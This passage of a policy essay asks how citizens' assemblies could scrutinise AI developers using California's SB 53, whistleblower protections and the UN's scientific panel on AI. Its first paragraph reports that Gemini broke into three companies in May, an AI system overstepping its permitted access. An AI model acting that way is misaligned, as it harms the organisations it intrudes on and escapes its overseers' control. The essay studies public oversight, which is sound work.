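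An assembly can now compare a developer's conduct with the framework the law requires it to publish, and ask about any difference. Incident reports are less useful, because in California they go to the state's emergency services office and not to the public. SB 53 was already in force when Gemini broke into the three companies in May. Google may have reported the break-ins confidentially, or they may not have met the law's definition of a critical incident. The public couldn't tell which, and first heard about them in September. An assembly with official backing could ask the state how many reports each developer had filed and what kinds of harm they concerned, without asking for technical details.

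Employees can reveal things that a company leaves out of its reports. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress from a coalition that supports whistleblowers, argues that insiders have been essential to exposing harm from AI but face enormous barriers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers within the company. It doesn't list citizens' assemblies, so an engineer who warned one directly would be taking a risk, and might do better to go to the attorney general, whom the assembly could then question.

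Events at OpenAI suggest this risk is real. In autumn 2026 the company fired three employees who worked on safety, apparently over how they had shared information with outside researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the people investigating the Hugging Face incident. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues at OpenAI will probably be more careful about what they tell the new assessors. The fired employees can speak more freely now, and an assembly could call them as witnesses.

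### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has tried to limit conflicts of interest among the experts who advise governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Several developers could therefore each have staff on the panel, but none could have more than two. The rules are looser than those for the FDA's committees, where a voting member with a financial conflict needs a formal waiver.

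A citizens' assembly could use the panel's disclosures to see which of the panel's experts have ties to developers, and could ask the others whether they agree with a disputed finding. A summary of the evidence from scientists in many countries would also make the assembly less dependent on whichever witnesses its organisers happened to know. But the panel assesses existing research and has no power to demand a company's records. If it had surveyed published work in October 2026, it would have struggled, like any other outsider, to see that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.
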